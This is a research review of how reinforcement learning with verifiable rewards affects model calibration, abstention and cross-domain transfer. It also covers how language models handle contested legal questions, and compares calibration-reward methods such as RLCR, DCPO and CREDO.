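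The average combines very different results. DeepScaleR, a small model trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1 points on code and lost 23.3 elsewhere.

The 18 models also differed in size, data and algorithm. To isolate the effect of the training questions, the team trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with GRPO, each time on 40,000 questions from a different area. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance on a combined group of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking questions. Training on non-mathematical subjects did improve performance on mathematics and code. Because the group mixes several fields, these results do not show the effect on law alone.

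The effects of training also depend on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to changes in which strategies a model tries. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and grouped the answers by method. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 methods per question before training and 2.66 after, although 12.7 per cent of the later answers used a method absent from the earlier sample. In their theory, training favours strategies that worked on the training problems, so performance on a new task improves if the task needs those strategies and declines if it needs ones that training has made rare.

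In mathematics, losing a valid method may do little harm, since the remaining methods lead to the same answer. Narrow and broad readings of a legal precedent, however, can lead to opposite answers. If training on mathematics made a model less likely to try both readings, it could also remove one of the two conclusions, though the study did not test this.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the choice of training questions from the choice of reward. Training on chat requests with a learned reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. RLVR on mathematics transferred less well to chat. When a verifier supplied the reward, performance on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the training questions, while a reward model produced larger gains as the questions became more open-ended.

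### Abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright because they omit a necessary fact, rest on a false premise, have no agreed answer or depend on a person's point of view. Its 20 datasets include moral dilemmas and medical questions. Its definition of abstention includes caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so a reply saying that experts disagree would normally count.

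The best evidence about RLVR comes from Tulu 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions then made it abstain less often. The pattern was consistent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Small differences between stages are uncertain, because the language model that classified replies as abstentions matched human labels only 88 per cent of the time.

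The same study's best-known figure is an average drop of 24 per cent in abstention among reasoning models. It comes from a distilled R1 model and s1.1, both trained on examples of reasoning, so it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Both models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

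Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of binary rewards more directly. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and to 8 per cent after it.

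They then repeated the training after making a tenth of the problems unanswerable, usually by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague, and rewarded "I don't know" on those problems. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after each kind of training.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
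|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The change worked well for three of the four models. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, though it fell by up to 10 on one small test. The factual results are harder to interpret because the study includes only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined every one would score 100 per cent.

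Creating the unanswerable problems was difficult. Two of the researchers checked a sample, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. They judged that about 87 per cent of the problems from their chosen language model were properly unanswerable. Deciding whether a legal question has an answer is likely to be harder.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

A model can become more accurate outside its training domain while its confidence becomes less reliable. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward in two runs, one on mathematics and one on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

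| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |

Calibration improved on the kinds of questions the model was trained on and worsened on others. Higher accuracy could explain the improvement even if the model had not become more cautious. After training on mathematics, its accuracy there was 0.73 and its calibration error was 0.26, which add up to about 0.99. A model that was almost always close to fully confident would produce these figures, and its calibration error would fall whenever its accuracy rose. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy rose too little to improve calibration.

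The trained models' confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After training on HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer was no more likely to have the higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, both on HotpotQA and on average across the other datasets. The untrained model's confidence was only slightly better at separating them.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that good calibration carried over from mathematics to obscure factual questions, but the reward included confidence and was not binary.

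### Gaps in the evidence

The transfer experiments cover few of the combinations that matter for contested questions.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Abstention | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Hu and colleagues, within a mixed group | Not tested | Not tested |
| Medicine | Hu and colleagues, within a mixed group | Kirichenko and colleagues, within a mixed collection | Not tested |
| Ethics | Not tested | Kirichenko and colleagues, within a mixed collection | Not tested |
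| Unanswerable questions | Not applicable | Kirichenko and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | Not tested |

"Not tested" means that none of these transfer studies measured the effect in that field of training on mathematics or code with binary rewards. Shi and colleagues name legal questions and clinical decisions as areas that need further evaluation. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains models to state their confidence on mathematics and code, and acknowledges that such data does not fully capture fields where correctness is ambiguous.

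Measuring calibration on a legal exam would fill only part of the gap, because the answer key would not show any disagreement among lawyers. For a direct test, researchers would train copies of one model with and without binary rewards, then ask each copy what share of lawyers would give each answer to a set of contested questions. They would also need a panel of lawyers to answer the same questions separately. None of these studies includes such a panel.

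## How current models answer contested legal questions

Split decisions by appeal courts can partly substitute for a panel of lawyers, because when one of three judges dissents, competent experts with the same file have answered the same question differently. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned 500 such decisions from the US courts of appeals into questions for language models.

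### The same question, 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They instructed it to change the names, present both sides equally strongly and not hint at who had won. They then asked three leading models of 2024 each question 20 times, in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, set to 0. Some randomness remains even then, possibly because the companies' servers do the arithmetic in varying orders. The researchers called a model unstable on a question if it picked different parties in different runs.

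| Model | Questions on which the model was unstable | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Someone who asks a model only once cannot see this instability. If a model picks the claimant in 14 runs and the defendant in six, each run still names a single winner and gives a full analysis in support. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in how they weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was more extensive than necessary. The models called the restriction necessary when they upheld it and excessive when they struck it down. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not score how certain the answers sounded, so their results don't show how often an unstable model writes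 a confident opinion.

Stable answers can also mislead. The judges had split on every question, but Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89 per cent of them, so asking it again would seldom have revealed that the point was contested. Instability is also a poor sign that a question is especially open. Which questions a model answered inconsistently depended mostly on the model, since the models' stability scores barely correlated with one another (0.12 to 0.18).

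The published margins of error for agreement with the court are about one percentage point, but they were calculated as if a model's 10,000 answers were independent. Those answers cover only 500 different questions, so a fairer margin is about four points, and none of the models was clearly better or worse than a coin toss at picking the winner. The models agreed with one another much more often than with the court, on 70 to 79 per cent of answers. This may be because the summaries favoured one side on some questions, or because similar training gave the models similar leanings.

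### Newer models and the skill of counsel

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) is the nearest thing to a rerun on newer models. It used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal issue, the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave their most common answer 89 to 97 per cent of the time. This does not mean that they are more stable than GPT-4o was, because a model that gave its usual answer 95 per cent of the time on every question would still change sides at least once in 20 runs on 64 per cent of the questions.

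Their main experiment concerned argument. A judge should be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on which side hired the better lawyer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each receiving the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because the software assigned the sides at random, each advocate would win about half the time if skill made no difference. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability is

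|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

so a judge that sides with one advocate in 75 of 100 contests scores 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, which means that the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. The lower scores overstate the effect. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04, since one advocate in each pair would get a few extra wins by luck.

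The table shows results for five of the judges. The first column of figures is for the most uneven pair of advocates, and the last two columns show how often a judge changed its answer after reading an argument for the other side.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when the arguments swapped places | Usual answer, no arguments | Changed sides, new conversation | Changed sides, same conversation |
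|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 92% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 92% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% | 82% | 77% |

A low score in the first column doesn't necessarily reflect independent judgement. GPT-5-nano looked hard to persuade when it was given arguments from both sides, but it was usually persuaded when it was given arguments from only one. Suttle and Lillis infer that the model could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and so decided partly at random.

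They also conclude that the order of the arguments affects results beyond ordinary instability. That is convincing for Claude, which almost always repeated its answer when given no arguments, but less convincing for Gemini. A model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time will contradict itself on 8 to 15 per cent of repeated requests anyway, depending on how its other answers are spread across cases, and Gemini's 11 per cent falls within that range.

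Claude changed sides far more often when the opposing argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. A client who argued against Claude's first opinion would therefore have had about an even chance of getting the opposite one.

Nobody knows how persuadable a good judge should be, and Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges. They did ask two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, and the graduates agreed on only 100, barely more than chance would produce. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges generally did. The model judges ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

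### What counts as reasonable

Many legal questions depend on what is reasonable, and lay people's views matter for most of these. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how many days a government may detain an immigrant before removal. They asked about half of the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They asked the models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

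The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and companies more than the human respondents did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues present these as initial findings that need more systematic research.

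Some of the missing variety comes from comparing one model with many people. Twenty answers from one model are like one person answering 20 times, and most people would probably repeat themselves too. The difference still matters if a court or company uses one model in place of a jury or survey. The researchers also told the models to reply with only a number, so the models could not say that people disagree.

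### Following the law more closely than judges

In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The researchers varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant and whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. The judges' decisions followed their sympathies more than the precedent, while law students given the same test followed the precedent more. For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o 100 times, and it decided much as the students had. When the precedent supported upholding the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, compared with 40 per cent of the judges.

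Posner and Saran call GPT-4o's approach formalist, because it relied on legal authority alone, and the judges' approach realist, because moral or practical considerations also influenced them. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it to process. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, some using the full texts, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges'.

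Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. The real judges' votes varied much more between versions. When the precedent favoured conviction, 40 per cent of the judges upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction and all of them upheld the defiant defendant's, although only about eight judges saw each version. GPT-4o therefore estimated the distribution of expert votes poorly even when asked for it directly.

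Posner and Saran's next experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A court has valued a car passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must choose which state's law applies. In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the rest, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* takes that to be the state where both parties lived.

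GPT-5 gave the designers' answer every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave it 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' "errors" under the South Dakota standard may be legitimate uses of the discretion it allows. GPT-5's perfect score under that standard therefore shows only that it read the standard as the designers did, and other readings may also be correct.

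### What training can explain

None of these experiments varied the training method, so none of their findings can be attributed to verifiable rewards. Such rewards are least likely to explain the instability of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which came out before RLVR spread through the industry in 2025. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28 per cent), a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though its temperature was fixed at 1. This is slight evidence against the idea that such training makes legal answers less stable, but o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, which could explain the lower rate.

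Suttle and Lillis compared pairs of set-ups, one with more reasoning and one with less. Several pairs used the same trained model with different settings, so those comparisons measure the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training.

Rewards for single correct answers may teach models to treat legal standards as rules, which could explain the perfect scores in *Silicon Formalism*, including Gemini 3 Pro's. The older models without built-in reasoning did worst. But GPT-4o was already formalist in the war crimes case, and so were the law students, so formalism can have other causes. Posner and Saran suggest that models absorb the "official story" in their training text, in which judges simply apply the law. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's readiness to give way to a user to training for helpfulness. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, as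 some of the mathematics studies did, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a problem that even a perfectly stable model could have. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model applies only one reading of a term that has several legitimate readings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose among them.

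One example is *Snell*, an American insurance case that raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT answered that the installation "can be considered part of landscaping", though other prompts produced the opposite answer.

Many critics of this practice doubt that models are reliable. Harvard Law School describes work by a researcher named Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to test whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader" of legal texts. According to a colleague, the work showed that the models do not yet interpret texts as people do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead question the assumption that there is one ordinary meaning. "Landscaping" could mean improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the ground.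 A judge who chooses among these readings should explain the choice, and the losing side can attack the explanation on appeal. ChatGPT's answer chose a reading without showing that there was a choice to make. A deduction about Hart's toy car would do the same if it assumed that the car is a "vehicle".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the problem could be worse if every model gave the same reading, because the word would then seem to have only one meaning. They accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful, and some queries do little harm. For example, Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98°F (about 37°C) day, which is mostly a question of fact.

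Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often models collapse ambiguities. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Where the grading rules did not address a point, one examiner read them differently from the other two, and none of the models adopted that examiner's reading. A developer who chose the model that agreed most with the examiners would therefore get the majority's reading by default. Only one examiner dissented, so the result may not apply to other disagreements.

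### Harm to clients, judges and the law

Suppose a builder is thinking of suing a customer. Winning would bring in £100,000 after costs, and losing would cost £80,000. The case depends on a legal point on which judges are evenly split, and the customer offers £30,000 to settle. A trial is worth £10,000 on average (0.5 × £100,000 − 0.5 × £80,000), so the builder should accept. But if a model answers that the builder should win and leaves out the split, the builder may put the chance of winning at 90 per cent, which makes a trial seem worth £82,000. The builder then turns the offer down and is £20,000 worse off on average.

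An unstable model can mislead both parties. If it favours the builder in 70 per cent of runs and each party asks once, there is a 21 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.3) that both receive an answer in their own favour, making a settlement harder to reach. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example that predates the spread of chatbots, the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers may rely on the result and learn only later that courts disagree about it.

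A judge who asks a model what a word means may never consider the reading that would have favoured the other side. If the model also reads the parties' arguments, its answer may depend on who could afford the better advocate. Human judges are open to the same influence, and it is unknown whether models are more or less susceptible to it.

Courts can reconsider a rule only if someone brings a case that challenges it. In the dredge case, a model's answer that presented the appeals court's precedents as settled law would have discouraged Stewart from pursuing the appeal that succeeded in the Supreme Court. Using several models might not help much. Answers from the three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested matched one another far more often than they matched the courts' decisions, so lawyers who consult different models could still drop the same arguments. These harms are predictions,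 since none of the researchers followed real clients or judges over time.

### Human certainty and the value of consistency

Defenders of these systems can point out that judges also write with more certainty than they have. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result.

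Consistency also has value, because a model that always decided the same file the same way would remove the lottery that Fischman found in New York asylum cases. Yonathan Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) adds that judges who say how ordinary people would see a situation are often accused of relying on elite intuitions, while only wealthy litigants can afford surveys. A model that predicted lay opinion well would be a cheap way to check those intuitions.

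But a judgment has safeguards that a chatbot's answer usually lacks. In all the 500 American cases, one judge dissented openly, so a reader could see that the point was contested even if each opinion sounded certain. The losing party could also ask a higher court to review the decision.

Current models also aren't reliably consistent enough to justify hiding a disagreement. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always repeated its answer when it had only the facts, sometimes picked a different winner when the order of the two arguments was swapped. A model could also be consistent without giving one-sided answers, by telling both the builder and the customer that judges are evenly divided on the point.

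## Rewards for stating honest probabilities

A model could tell the builder and the customer that judges are evenly divided, but a binary reward does not encourage this. Several research teams have therefore made the reward depend partly on the probability the model states. How the developer fills in the answer key largely determines whether that probability describes expert opinion.

### The RLCR reward

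Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

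Damani and colleagues prove that this reward encourages both accuracy and honesty. Suppose an answer has a probability p of matching the key. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the last term is smallest when q equals p, so the policy maximizes its reward by stating the true probability. A penalty with this property is a proper scoring rule. A policy that states the true probability receives an average reward of p², which rises with p, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to match the key. In theory, then, rewarding calibration does not reduce accuracy.

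### Why the penalty must be bounded

The Brier penalty alone would favour nonsensical answers over answers that are probably right. A nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of 0 incurs no penalty, while an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right incurs an average penalty of 0.21 even if the policy states 0.7. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, had this flaw. The extra point for a correct answer fixes it by giving the answer that is probably right a higher average reward.

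One point is not enough for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Combined with one point for correctness, it gives an honest policy an average reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right. A policy would therefore score higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer unless it could find one with at least a 65 per cent chance of being right.

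Awarding more points for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. The proof requires that, at any stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the points for correctness. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1.

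### Results inside and outside the training domain

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR twice, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed to answer, so the policy often had to guess. They compared these runs with the binary-reward runs described earlier.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, binary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, binary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
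|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, it roughly halved the error that the binary reward produced, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on average.

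Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model trained with a binary reward had an error of 0.34 even when it wrote the analysis.

In another mathematics run, the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of such analysis. This lowered calibration error on unfamiliar datasets to 0.18, but accuracy on those datasets fell to 43.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 47.8 per cent.

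The trained models could also contradict themselves. The team sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. A legal model with this fault might call Tom's contract valid with 0.8 confidence in one run and invalid with 0.7 confidence in the next.

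### Two answer keys for the 70–30 question

In these experiments, each question had one stored answer, so a confidence of 0.7 meant the policy might have made a mistake. For Tom's contract, even a policy given the exact split among the 100 lawyers could not predict which answer a randomly chosen lawyer would give. The table shows what several outputs would earn under RLCR.

| Output | Average reward if the key comes from a random lawyer | Reward if the key holds the majority's answer |
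|---|---|---|
| "Yes", confidence 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| "Yes", confidence 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| "Yes", confidence 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "No", confidence 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| "Contested", confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key is drawn at random from the lawyers' answers, the best output is "yes" with a confidence of 0.7, the share of lawyers who answered "yes", but if the key is the majority answer, the best confidence is 1.0. After training on many such questions with majority keys, a policy could state 1.0 and be marked right every time. Its calibration error would be zero, even though it would overstate the lawyers' support for each answer by 30 percentage points.

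If the answer key records the majority view, a policy would state a probability below 1.0 when it is uncertain which side has the majority, but that probability would measure only this uncertainty. The policy could assign a probability of 0.9 to most lawyers saying yes whether the split is 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

Even with a randomly drawn key, the policy still learns to argue only for the majority's answer, because "no" with a confidence of 0.3 earns far less than "yes" with 0.7, although both convey the same split. A single probability also doesn't explain why the other 30 lawyers disagree. But it does let readers apply a threshold, so the company that should sign on a Sunday only if the chance of validity is above 80 per cent can see that 0.7 is too low.

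### How GRPO can undo an honest reward

Some training algorithms can push the stated confidence back towards 1.0 even when the answer key comes from a randomly chosen lawyer. Suppose the policy answers Tom's question "yes" eight times, four times with a stated confidence of 0.7 and four times with 0.8.

If the lawyer said yes, the outputs that state 0.7 and 0.8 receive rewards of 0.91 and 0.96. If the lawyer said no, they receive −0.49 and −0.64. The second gap is three times as wide, which is how the Brier score compensates for "no" being the rarer answer. But standard GRPO divides each gap by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. Outputs that state 0.8 then have an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, and those that state the honest 0.7 average −0.4. Without the division, the average is −0.005 for 0.8 and +0.005 for 0.7, so training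 favours the honest number.

Bereket and Leskovec, whose simulated model learned to state 0.99, found the same effect in a real language model. They used a logarithmic reward to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Their calculations show the same bias for a Brier reward, though they did not train a model with one. Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained with RLCR.

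### Learning a distribution from single votes

The clearest test of whether a model can learn a split from one vote per question comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained model judges to read a request and two chatbot answers, A and B, and to state the probability that a randomly chosen member of a given population would prefer B. If y is 1 when the sampled voter preferred B and 0 otherwise, the reward for stating q is

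1 − (q − y)²

and an output without a readable probability earns 0. There is no separate reward for correctness. None is needed, because the judge always states the probability of the same event and cannot switch to an answer whose result is easier to predict.

The training set had 50,000 requests with one vote each. To test the judges, the team collected ten votes on each of 1,000 other requests and compared each judge's predicted probability with the share of votes for B. The table gives the mean squared error.

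| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge, no training | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 requests with ten votes each (better of two versions) | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward worked best for both models. For Gemma, though, it was only slightly better than temperature scaling, a much cheaper correction.

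The remaining errors were also large. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Some of this error is noise, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of a population's split. Noise can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076, which leaves a typical miss of at least about 23 points.

Li and colleagues also report calibration error, but they measure it against the majority's preference. A judge that stated exactly 0.7 for every 70–30 split would then have an error of 0.3, so the squared error is a better guide to whether a judge has learned how opinion is divided.

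The fine-tuning and the main reinforcement learning runs both used 50,000 votes, but the fine-tuning votes covered 5,000 requests, while the reinforcement learning votes covered 50,000, with one vote on each. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, the team also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 requests. It did worse than when trained on the 50,000, which suggests that variety among the requests mattered more than knowing precisely how the votes split on each one.

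Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, cast the votes. It did so while playing one of seven personas chosen at random, such as a safety advocate, someone who values concision or an everyday user. The everyday user was four times as likely to be chosen as each of the others. The researchers therefore wrote much of the disagreement into the instructions. Seven personas played by one model may also disagree more predictably than real people do.

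The team tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labelled. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority of experts in 73 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-4 did so in 66 per cent. But because the test used only the majority's preference, it does not show whether the judge could predict how the experts split.

Even so, the experiment shows that yes-or-no labels can carry information about disagreement. If 70 per cent of the votes on similar questions favour B, the average Brier penalty is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.7. This works only if each label records the vote of one person drawn at random from the population, not the majority's preference.

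### Training reasoning and confidence separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole output, so a poorly chosen confidence also lowers the probability of the reasoning that came before it. Ma and colleagues instead split the output in two. In their method, DCPO, the reasoning and answer receive an advantage based only on correctness, while the confidence statement receives its own advantage based on the reward

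−|q − t|, where t = λ × (share of the group's answers that were right) + (1 − λ) × c

If five of eight answers are right and λ is 0.5, the target confidence t is 0.81 for the right answers and 0.31 for the wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues argue that a shared reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict during training. Under their assumptions, when a model is overconfident, a small change that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration, and vice versa. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best final policy, not the steps that lead to it.

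They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Fan and colleagues later repeated the comparison on mathematics and code, with three training runs per method. Each cell below gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

| Method | Mathematics (Ma and colleagues) | Mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | Code (Fan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a binary reward | 57.4%, 0.372 | 70.6%, 0.199 | 58.1%, 0.182 |
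| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 55.3%, 0.075 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 72.2%, 0.217 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

RLCR lost accuracy in all three comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The loss was larger on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where Ma and colleagues measured 32.8 per cent for RLCR, 40.0 for the binary reward and 41.6 for DCPO. (The GRPO model was more accurate when it did not have to state a confidence, averaging 60.4 per cent over the five benchmarks.) DCPO kept most or all of the accuracy in both studies, but in the repeat its calibration was worse than RLCR's. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on their own training tasks, so the loss from RLCR seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

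DCPO would also be a poor choice for Tom's contract, because the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a random lawyer supplies the key and every output says yes. If the lawyer said yes, the whole group is right and the target is 1, and otherwise the target is 0. The average penalty for stating q is then

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

which is lowest at q = 1. The policy would learn complete certainty from a key that contains the lawyers' split. Tests on mathematics cannot reveal this weakness, because the answer key there does not vary from one lawyer to another.

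Squared error avoids the problem, and Fan and colleagues use it in their method, CREDO. CREDO takes the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols in its vocabulary, instead of asking the model to write a number, and trains that confidence directly towards a target like DCPO's. CREDO was more accurate and better calibrated than the other methods on both mathematics and code.

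Fan and colleagues found that written confidences cluster on a few values. In mathematics, RLCR's answers gave only 15 usable confidence thresholds, compared with 372 for CREDO. A model that rounds both 0.75 and 0.85 to 0.8 would hide the difference that matters to the company deciding whether to sign on a Sunday.

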